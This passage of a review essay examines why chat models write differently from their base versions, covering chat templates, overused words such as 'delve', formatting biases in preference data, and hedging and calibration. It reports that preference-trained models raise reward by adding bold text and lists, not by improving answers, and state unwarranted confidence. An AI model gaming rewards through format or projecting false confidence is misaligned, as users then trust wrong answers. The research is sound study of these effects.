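Mahapatra's main explanation is "context shift". Training collections hold many kinds of text, but users mostly ask for explanations, so a model draws on the expository part of what it has learned. Once a text contains headers and lists, the model also tends to add more of them. Much of this is plausible, since a person's essay on remote work would also use "in conclusion" more often than a random page of training text. The low figure for semicolons may have a similar cause. The Pile, the collection used as the baseline for most of the models, has six times as many semicolons as Dolma, the other baseline, probably because the Pile contains so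 much program code.

The more surprising claim is that alignment tuning has no significant effect on these patterns. It rests on four pairs of models, with the average ratios given here as multiples:

| Pair | Base model | Chat model | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
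| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. Values above 0.25 mean that chance could explain the differences, but they do not show that base and chat models are equal. Three of the four averages more than doubled, and four pairs are too few for some tests to detect a difference. A sign test, for example, counts only how many pairs went up. Even if all four had risen, its p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. To show equality, Mahapatra would have had to decide how small a difference counts as negligible and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller.

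The averages can also depend heavily on one feature and on the choice of baseline. Headers, at 209,675 percent, contribute about 87 of the 104.60 average for OLMo's chat version. That ratio is so high because Dolma, the baseline for OLMo, contains almost no headers. Against the Pile, the same rate of headers would be only about 2.6 times the baseline. In addition, the Mistral pair combines a base model from version 0.3 with a chat model from version 0.2.

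The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B are the pair that fits the claim. The base version used "delve into" more than any of the other 12 models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had both versions write on ten essay topics, and the base version produced 28 pieces of Markdown formatting, compared with 5 from the chat version. A base model can therefore write in a style thought typical of chatbots when the task is an essay. However, its training text may have included essays by chatbots, and ten topics are a small sample.

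Mahapatra also never varied the context. Every model received the same 15 requests for expository writing, such as one for "a detailed analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of remote work". To test whether context causes the style, Mahapatra would have needed to request other kinds of text as well, and he or she acknowledges that the explanation lacks a causal test.

### The same model under different prompts

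Milička and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed the prompt and kept the model the same. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue the same English texts under two system prompts. The short one was an instruction to continue in the same manner and style. The long one was ChatGPT's leaked system prompt from November 2023, which identifies the model as ChatGPT. When they grouped all the models' results by their scores on Biber's six dimensions, GPT-3.5 with the long prompt scored closer to GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5 with the short prompt.

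The two runs used the same model, so training cannot explain this difference. The shift was large and fairly uniform across genres, whereas changing the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on style. The newer models may have had the assistant's role so firmly built in that they wrote this way without the long prompt.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prompt, because the position of the instruction changed too. ChatGPT's prompt contains no instruction to continue a text, so the researchers added one after each excerpt. The assistant's role also didn't always make the writing less human. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5 ranked near the bottom in English but in the top quarter in Czech.

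In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same requests with and without the chat template. They measured how much the answers varied by meaning on six tasks, and by topic, place or title on the other three. The answers varied more without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, Llama 3 8B's semantic diversity doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 without it. When they asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times, the answers with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those without it also covered sports, health and politics. Sentence counts and text lengths also varied more without the template, so it affected form as well as subject.

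They also tried two formats in between. One kept the template's layout but replaced its markers with meaningless ones. The other dropped the markers and kept only the words "user" and "assistant". With both formats, the answers were still much less varied than with a bare request. The second result fits register theory especially well, because two ordinary words naming the participants were enough to narrow the answers. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar effect in 14 models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote about a river or a weaver with the template. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

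These experiments show that the prompt matters, but they don't show that training is unimportant. A template works as a cue because tuning has paired it with an assistant's answers thousands of times. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.2 3B and tested it both ways. With the template, it solved 39 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 26 percent for the base model. Without the template, the same tuned model solved only 24 percent. Some of what it had learned appeared only in the situation in which it had learned it. (On one set of programming problems the pattern reversed, with 16 percent solved with the template and 30 percent without.)

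### Continuing a text and reading a situation

Continuing a text and writing from a description test different abilities. After 500 words of a memoir, a model can keep using contractions by copying the pattern, without any grasp of who is writing to whom. If it has only a description, it must work out which grammatical features suit the situation. Register theory is about this link between situation and grammar, and a model could be good at continuing texts but bad at choosing grammar to fit a situation.

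The descriptions that Nieth and colleagues used still left the model partly in its usual role as an assistant. For fiction, the system prompt told the model it was a member of a writing forum, but its turn began with the prewritten words "Certainly, here is my answer:". The story therefore followed an assistant's opening, which may account for some of its distance from human fiction.

To check whether the wording of the description mattered, they also rewrote the prompt for spoken conversation in several versions that differed in order, tone and formality. The models' distances from human speech changed somewhat, but their ranking stayed the same, and the results for any two versions correlated at 0.985 or higher. A prompt's phrasing thus seems to matter less than the situation it describes, at least in the one register they checked.

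Base models may answer a request by adding more requests, and chat models tend to treat a bare excerpt as a task, so most researchers prompt the two kinds of model differently. Any difference in the output then reflects both the training and the prompt.

The extra run in which Li and colleagues gave the base model an instruction shows how much this matters for stories. They placed the instruction before the story as ordinary text, without a chat template. The fuller results for *The New Yorker* were these:

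| Measure | Human | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic steps | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| Sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41.0% | 79.0% | 68.9% | 36.5% | 20.7% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 35.0% | 45.1% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

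The prompt cannot explain the more even themes, and it accounts for only about 10 of the 58 points by which conflict, surprise and curiosity fell. Only with *The New Yorker* does it account for most of the drop in style variation from the base model to the final one, at nearly nine-tenths. With the other two sources, the instruction hardly changed this variation (0.75 to 0.78 and 0.95 to 1.01), and tuning then reduced it to about 0.5 and 0.3.

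Length may also play a part. The base model's continuations averaged six sentences, compared with 42 for the final model, and a style average over so few sentences is noisy. In the main experiment, correcting for the number of sentences cut the base model's variation from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level.

### Crossing the model with the prompt

A fair test would give every type of prompt to both versions of a model. The usual comparison can then be split into two parts:

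chat model with template − base model with plain text
= (chat model with plain text − base model with plain text)
+ (chat model with template − chat model with plain text).

The difference between a base model and a chat model used with its template has two parts: the effect of training under the same prompt, and the effect of the template on the same weights. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured both in eight pairs of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, for instance by describing the computation happening as they wrote. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12 percent of the base models' answers, 36 percent of the chat models' answers without the template and 53 percent with it. Training therefore accounts for 24 points of the 41-point rise, and the template for 17.

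The split can also reveal changes that the usual comparison hides. Claims to feel or wonder appeared in 5.5 percent of the base models' answers, 15 percent of the chat models' answers without the template, and 1 percent of the chat models' answers with it. Training raised the rate and the template more than reversed the increase, so comparing the base models only with the templated chat models shows what looks like a small decline.

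Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the same three combinations on stories, using five pairs of base and chat models. To get usable stories from the base models, they had to supply the first 20 tokens of a human story with each prompt. Under the same plain prompt, all five chat models wrote less varied stories than their base versions, so training reduces variety even when the prompt stays the same. Adding the template reduced it further in nearly every comparison.

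Neither work tests the fourth combination, a base model with a chat template. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when it received one, because the special markers meant nothing to it. Plain labels such as "user" and "assistant", with a few sample exchanges, would put the base model in the same situation in a form that it can read. The combinations covered so far are these:

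| Work | Base, plain text | Base, with instruction or roles | Chat, plain text | Chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maczan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yun and colleagues (variety tests) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A complete experiment would fill all four columns for several situations, such as a news report, a chat between friends and an answer to a stranger's question, and would include human texts from each. The right comparison for an assistant's answers is people's answers to strangers' questions, since comparing the assistant with novels or phone calls mixes the effect of the situation with that of the machine. Base and chat models would write alike under the same prompt if the situation alone set the register, and each would keep its own style under every prompt if training alone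 set it. If the template changed the chat model's style much more than plain role labels changed the base model's, that would suggest that tuning had taught the chat model how to respond to being addressed as an assistant. None of these four works counts Biber features, so they don't show how much of the rise in nominalizations and participial clauses comes from the prompt.

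## Which training stage changes vocabulary and formatting

Chat models write differently from their base versions even under the same plain prompt, so training must account for part of the change. Any of several training stages could make a model write "delve" or add bullet points more often. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers may contain more of both. In preference training, raters may tend to pick answers that have them. RLVR could strengthen a habit that happens to go along with correct answers. A developer who wants to remove the habit needs to know which stage caused it, because rewriting the examples won't help much if the raters are responsible.

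### Do raters like "delve"?

Scientists began to write "delve" far more often after ChatGPT came out. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, measured the change in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, where "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They listed 50 words whose use had jumped for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron", and found that ChatGPT-3.5 overused 21 of them, including "intricate" and "underscores", when it wrote abstracts.

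To test whether tuning was responsible, they measured the per-word uncertainty of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them. The base model's uncertainty was about the same on both (1.62 and 1.63), while the chat model's was lower on ChatGPT's text (0.89) than on the human text (1.05). This points to tuning, but features of ChatGPT's style other than the 21 words could also have produced the gap.

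They then tested whether human raters prefer the overused words. ChatGPT wrote two abstracts for each of 30 papers, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and 201 participants in India chose between them. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). In half of the pairs, "delve" appeared in the first sentence of one abstract, and participants clearly preferred the other. In the remaining pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstracts with the overused words. Some participants may have recognized "delve" as a sign of AI. The design also put the overused words at a disadvantage, because an abstract that has to include "surpasses" reads badly if the word doesn't fit the content.

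Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, changed both parts of the method. They took the words from a comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B, which continued 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of these more often than the human authors too. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. (Some increases were accidents of the sample. "Radar" made the top 20 because several of the abstracts were about radar.)

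For the new experiment, the chat model wrote hundreds of abstracts for each paper without any instruction about vocabulary. Juzek and Ward scored each abstract by adding up, for all its words,

score = Σ (percentage increase from base to chat) / 1,000.

The study removed abstracts with the most notorious words, such as "delve", and picked the 30 pairs of about the same length with the largest difference in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. The study recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Nearly half failed the quality checks, mainly by missing instructions hidden in the text, which left 4,039 ratings.

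This time participants chose the high-scoring abstract in 52.4 percent of cases. A chi-square test gave p < 0.01, but that test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported z-value of 33.2 compares the share of 52.4 percent with zero, whereas the relevant comparison is with 50 percent:

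z = (0.524 − 0.500) / (0.524 / 33.2) ≈ 1.5.

A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance, so the evidence for a preference is weaker than it first appears. People also seem to have disliked "nuanced," much as they did "delve." When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced," 46.6 percent chose that abstract, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs.

Even if the 52 percent preference were reliable, it would show only that raters could teach a model these words, not that Meta's raters did. The chat version of Llama had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which may have taught it the words instead. Juzek and Ward set this possibility aside because nobody had linked supervised fine-tuning to overused words, but few people had looked for a link.

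### Overuse before and after tuning

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi). The base and chat versions, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrote the second halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts published before ChatGPT. The researchers took a 50-word window from each text and recorded only whether each word appeared in it, so that a few texts repeating a technical term would not distort the result.

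If p is the share of windows that contain a word, the Lexical Alignment Score measures a model's overuse relative to people:

LAS = p(model) − p(human).

The Triangulated Preference Shift is meant to isolate the part that appears after the base stage:

TPS = min[p(chat) − p(human), p(chat) − p(base)] − max[0, p(base) − p(human)].

Suppose a word appears in 10 percent of human windows, 12 percent of the base model's and 20 percent of the chat model's. The chat model exceeds the human rate by 10 points and the base rate by 8. The score is the smaller of these, 8, minus the base model's excess over the human rate, 2, which gives 6. If the base model were already at 18 percent, the score would be 2 − 8 = −6, because most of the overuse would have existed before the tuning.

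Averaged over the six families, some of the scores were as follows, in percentage points:

| Word | Overuse in base models | Overuse in chat models | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These" | 2.2 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| "Furthermore" | not in top 20 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| "A" | 2.1 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| "Suggest" | 9.6 | 9.3 | not in top 20 |
| "That" (as a conjunction) | 12.7 | 6.5 | not in top 20 |

Base models overuse "suggest" just as much as chat models do. A comparison of only chat models and people would not show this, and would put the word near the top of any list of chatbot words.

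Most of the largest shifts are in function words, including "these", "this", "for" and the "to" of infinitives. This is partly because the scores are plain differences between shares, so a rare word like "delve" can't score high even if its use rises many times over. But the shifts are real, and they matter for register analysis. "These" before a noun and "that" after a verb both raise the score on Biber's sixth dimension, and tuning moved them in opposite directions. This may be partly why Milička and colleagues found almost no change on that dimension.

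Across all words, the chat models were closer to human authors than their base versions were in five of the six families. But when Juzek and colleagues counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the chat models were farther from human authors in four of the six. Complaints about "crucial" and "highlight" are therefore about the kinds of words whose use tuning tends to make less human.

Despite its name, Triangulated Preference Shift can't isolate the effect of preference training, because no formula applied to a base model and its finished chat version can separate that effect from the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The chat models also received a system message asking for only the continuation, which the base models did not. To separate the stages, researchers have to test intermediate versions of the model or alter the training data.

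### Adding a little bias to preference data

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) altered the data. They first looked for formatting biases in existing preference datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, the chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. The chosen answers were also more likely to contain bold text and lists. These differences alone don't prove a bias, since longer answers may be more useful.

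A stricter test used 200 pairs of answers for each feature, identical except that only one answer had the feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time, the one with emojis 86.75 percent and the one with a list 75.75 percent. Developers often use models like GPT-4 in place of human raters, so these preferences can end up in the training data.

The biases were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 rated specific qualities such as truthfulness and the scores were then averaged. The biases may therefore depend as much on what raters are asked to judge as on who the raters are.

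For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained others on the same data plus a few pairs in which the better answer had the feature and the worse one did not:

| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
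| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The bold and list pairs went into separate reward models. Even 0.70 percent is about 500 pairs at most. A bias this small would be hard to find by reading the data. A two-point preference for certain words, like the one in the 2025 experiment on abstracts, could have a similar effect if it is real.

Zhang and colleagues then used four of these reward models to train the chat version of Llama 3 8B with DPO. The model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the training pairs. All four resulting models used bold text and lists more often than before, including the one whose reward model had received no biased pairs. They argue that a model can raise its reward more easily by changing the format than by improving the answer.

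This experiment is the clearest causal evidence that preference training can change formatting, because it used controlled data. However, the starting model had already been through Meta's full tuning and tended to use bold text and lists. The experiment therefore shows how preference training amplifies a habit, but not how the habit started.

### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

Many readers associate chatbots with the pattern "It's not X, it's Y". *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counted its Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The five commercial models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Zhipu (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen), used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 times in a collection of human texts. The human rate is a rough baseline because it comes from only 38 occurrences, and the human texts answered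 different prompts from the models.

They also classified 307 of the models' uses with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Almost none were wrong, but 53 percent were unnecessary. In one commentary, a model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title mattered "not because he finally won", although nobody had said that was the reason. Of the 33 human uses they classified, 33 percent were unnecessary.

The open models behaved very differently. Peng and colleagues tested 12 versions of models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, from five families, including base models and versions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Ten of the 12 used the pattern fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, which is about half the human rate. Tuning still raised their use of it (these rates count all characters, including punctuation):

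| Model family | Change after supervised fine-tuning | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | not tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | not tested |

In the two families with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, DPO added more, about eight times as much in Tülu 3. But the changes are small, and some depend on which answers are counted. When Peng and colleagues left out cut-off answers, the increase after supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2 became a decrease. Much of MiMo's rate came from a few answers that repeated the pattern.

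The preference data show no clear preference for the pattern itself that would explain the increases after DPO. In Tülu 3's data, the pattern appeared in 86 of the chosen answers and 75 of the rejected ones, out of nearly 272,000 pairs. In OLMo 2's, it appeared in 253 and 200, out of nearly 377,000. After adjustment for answer length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, where 1 means no preference, and both confidence intervals included 1. The pattern may have been more common in chosen answers only because raters favored longer answers, which have more room for any given pattern.

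Some reward models seem to favor the "not X, but Y" pattern itself. Of the five that Peng and colleagues tested, three preferred it to "Y, not X" in 68 to 77 percent of the cases where they had a preference, even when the correction was unnecessary. One showed a weaker preference, and one favored the reverse order.

These results don't explain the commercial models' much higher rates. Those models are newer and probably larger, and their developers don't publish the training data or intermediate versions. Rates rose in the open models, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, as applied there, didn't raise them to the commercial models' level.

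### Measuring form separately from meaning

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed many features through training at once. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with 25 measures in five groups:

- meaning, including embeddings, sentence matching and shared word sequences;
- vocabulary, such as how varied and how common the words are;
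- grammar, including a profile of seven classes of function words;
- structure, such as length, paragraphs, headers and lists;
- presentation, including punctuation, emotion, bold text, and formulaic openings ("Great question!") and closings ("I hope this helps").

Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers, with three raters per pair, as a test of which measures match human judgment. They first rated overall similarity and, a day later, rated similarity in meaning and in form separately. The overall rating depended more on meaning (partial correlation 0.71), but form also mattered independently (0.33).

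The researchers then measured how alike 18 current models are. For each measure, they calculated the average distance D between two answers by the same model, by different models, and between random pairs of answers from the whole collection:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same).

If N = 1, answers by different models are as close as two answers by the same model. If N = 0, they are as far apart as random pairs. A selection of the results:

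| Measure | Correlation with human ratings of meaning | Correlation with human ratings of form | Likeness of models (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Sentence matching | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Function-word profile | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Use of lists | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Use of headers | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Formulaic opening | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
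| Formulaic closing | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Embeddings capture a topic well but not necessarily what an answer says about it. For example, two answers to a question about linear graphs scored 0.85 for similarity, although their definitions contradicted each other. Raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Karouzos and colleagues used embeddings to measure losses of "semantic diversity", so their measurements may miss cases where answers share a topic but make different points. The advantage of sentence matching is uncertain, though, because the two confidence intervals overlap and the raters often disagreed about meaning.

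Formatting strongly affected how similar raters judged two answers to be. Formulaic openings and closings had almost no effect, even though they are among the features that best distinguish models.

Qiu and colleagues also compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five open model families. Differences between models in whether they used lists shrank by 40 percent, but differences in length grew by 32 percent and differences in closings by 169 percent. On most measures that changed significantly, each model's answers also became more similar to one another.

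### Two models, stage by stage

Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. The distance between the two models' embeddings fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The other measures of meaning also showed the models becoming more similar during DPO.

Differences in form between the models mostly became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. By the end of RLVR, the models differed more in their headers, openings and closings than they had after supervised fine-tuning, but less in how densely they used lists. The difference in vocabulary diversity grew during DPO, then shrank during RLVR.

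These figures measure only the difference between two models, so they don't show how far either has moved. If DPO taught both models to use more lists, the difference in list density could shrink while both moved further from human writing. The starting point is also uncertain. The base models needed three sample answers in the prompt, and when those samples were unformatted, 18 to 24 percent of the models' answers were unusable. Qiu and colleagues therefore treat the base models only as a reference. Because the Allen Institute for AI developed both models, some of the convergence may come from similar training data.

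### Examples or preferences?

Three studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Peng and colleagues measured the rate of one pattern and found larger increases from DPO. Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between two models and found that many differences in form appear in supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of one model's answers and found that the stage at which variety collapses depends on the data. The two stages can also use different text. Supervised fine-tuning can introduce a habit that a model rarely showed before, because the model learns to predict someone else's text. When DPO uses the model's own answers, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it can only select among habits the model already has.

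Most likely, then, example answers introduce most conventions, such as headers and stock openings, and preference training makes some of them much more frequent. The evidence for this is fairly good for formatting and thin for vocabulary. There is almost none for the grammatical features that register analysts count, since none of these works tracks nominalizations or participial clauses from one stage to the next.

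A habit that a model picks up in one training stage may also have begun in a different stage of an older model's training. Developers now often use answers written by other chat models as examples for supervised fine-tuning, as the Allen Institute for AI did for OLMo 3's Think models. If raters taught an older model to write "underscore", a newer model can learn the word from the older model's answers during supervised fine-tuning, even if no rater preferred it this time.

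Peng and colleagues suggest testing their Mandarin pattern more cleanly by starting from the same fine-tuned model, keeping the prompts and amount of training fixed, and changing only the preference pairs that contain the pattern. Running the experiment from two starting models, one fine-tuned on answers by people and the other on answers by chat models, would also show how much of the pattern came from the fine-tuning examples.

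## Hedges, disclaimers and refusals

Chat models have a reputation for caution, which can mean hedges, disclaimers or refusals. Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore knee. "It's probably best to avoid it" is a hedged claim. "I'm an AI, not a doctor" is a disclaimer, which states the limits of the speaker or the risks of the advice. "I can't advise on medication" is a refusal, which leaves the question unanswered. Any of these can appear without the others. For example, "Avoid it. I'm an AI, not a doctor" contains a disclaimer but no hedge.

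Lin and colleagues counted both disclaimers and refusals as stylistic when they classified shifted tokens. But tuning can make some kinds of caution more common and others rarer. Comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Maczan showed that chat models comply with far fewer dangerous requests than their base versions and add far more disclaimers. Hedges, however, seem to become rarer after preference training, at least relative to expressions of certainty.

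### Stance in essays

Linguists use the term "stance markers" for words that show how certain writers are, how they feel about a claim, or that they are present in the text at all. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. They searched for about 140 markers and checked each occurrence by hand. The rates per 1,000 words were these:

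| Stance marker | Example | Students | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "perhaps" | 21.25 | 7.46 |
| Boosters | "certainly" | 9.88 | 3.05 |
| Attitude markers | "surprisingly" | 3.22 | 1.68 |
| Self-mentions | "I", "my" | 3.20 | 0.08 |

ChatGPT used about a third as many hedges as the students, and about a third as many boosters, which strengthen a claim. Its essays had 2.4 hedges for every booster, and the students' had 2.2. Its essays therefore contained far fewer markers of certainty or doubt, but by this ratio they were no bolder than the students'.

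The students used more stance markers than published research articles do, and ChatGPT used fewer, so the students are not a neutral standard. The prompt described ChatGPT as an expert in academic writing and asked for a persuasive style, which may have discouraged hedges but is unlikely to have discouraged boosters.

Markey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Dense and Disconnected*, compared a small set of ChatGPT texts in two genres with work by novice and published academic writers. The generated texts were denser with information and often read as "dialogically closed", leaving little room for other views. *Do LLMs write like humans?* cites earlier work that found fewer markers of certainty and doubt in ChatGPT-4's text, and its own counts show the same tendency. But GPT-4o used downtoners such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did. All the Llama models, including the base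 models, used them less often, so tuning can't be the only reason for the lower use.

When a prompt asks for honesty about uncertainty, models hedge quite a lot, and they seem to produce both useful hedges and empty ones. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) told four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write 75 essays and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi then separated markers that tie a claim to evidence or a degree of likelihood ("may", "some studies suggest") from "performed hesitancy", phrases that sound uncertain without saying what is in doubt. The models used 0.24 markers of the first kind per sentence, compared with 0.28 for human experts and 0.18 for non-experts, but they used performed hesitancy twice as often as either human group. They also left the question open at the end in 24 percent of essays, compared with 3 percent for experts.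 A language model classified the markers, and Bakhshi did not check its reliability against human coders, so the line between the two kinds is uncertain.

### Raters and reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the shortage of hedges to training. They first gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions, each with 49 prompts. Unless the prompt asked the model to reason aloud or state its certainty, at most 5 percent of answers expressed any certainty or doubt, partly because "(B)" is a complete answer to a multiple-choice question. When the prompt asked for the model's certainty, about 65 percent of answers expressed certainty or doubt. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", than weakeners, such as "maybe".

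They then compared models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version after RLHF did the opposite. Llama-2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. This suggests that preference training causes the shift, although only the GPT-3 comparison separates its effect from that of supervised fine-tuning.

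To find out why, they tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, paired with openings such as "I think it's". They also counted both kinds of expression in the human preference data behind that reward model:

| Kind of statement | Average reward | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | not applicable | not applicable |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
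| With a weakener | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedges and expressions of confidence (boosters) were both more common in the texts raters rejected, so raters seem to have preferred plain statements. That fits the low rates of both in ChatGPT's essays. The differences are only about half a percentage point or less, and hedged answers may simply have been worse. But experiments by Zhang and colleagues on bold text and lists showed that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a very small bias in its data.

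In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) controlled for answer quality by adding a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy of each answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when raters had rejected the answer. Models trained with RLHF or DPO also output higher confidence scores for their own answers than the supervised fine-tuned models they started from.

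Leng and colleagues reduced this bias by training the reward model on extra pairs that ranked high confidence above low for chosen answers and low above high for rejected ones. Preference training with the corrected reward model gave better-calibrated confidence at similar or higher accuracy. The bias therefore comes from the reward model's learned preferences, which developers can change.

### Whether hedges carry information

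People take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 participants a hard trivia question and the start of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on the system about 90 percent of the time when the opening expressed certainty, nearly as often when it was plain, and only about 10 percent of the time when it was hedged. If a model rarely hedges, users will therefore tend to trust its wrong answers as much as its right ones.

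In another experiment, participants got feedback after each of 50 questions. When the system gave confident wrong answers to five of the first 20, participants made the right choice in only 86 percent of the later rounds, even though its wording was reliable by then. When it instead hedged on five correct answers, they recovered to 98 percent.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups b by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

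ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in a group and N the total. If a model claims 90 percent confidence in every answer and gets 60 percent right, its error is 0.30.

The confidence in this formula can be the probability a model assigns to an answer or a number it writes in its response. Measured by probability, base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF make them worse even when accuracy improves, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites one explanation, that preference training concentrates probability on a single answer and neglects others that might be correct. The conversational format also contributes, because tuned models are more confident in an answer presented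 as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model tuned to score well on them should always guess.

Users see only a model's words, and in recent tests unprompted hedges were a weak guide to which answers were wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete form and in one with the key reference missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent, so a hedge is some evidence of error. But if one picks a wrong and a right answer at random and guesses that the more hedged one is wrong,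 the guess is correct only 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have suppressed some hedges.

When a question lacked a needed reference, the models asked for clarification or declined a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged wrong guesses about as often as wrong answers to complete questions (27 and 22 percent, a difference that chance could explain). Sadi and colleagues corrected 247 of their labels because their raters had marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers. In these replies, "I'm not sure" introduces a request for information, although it resembles a hedge on a claim.

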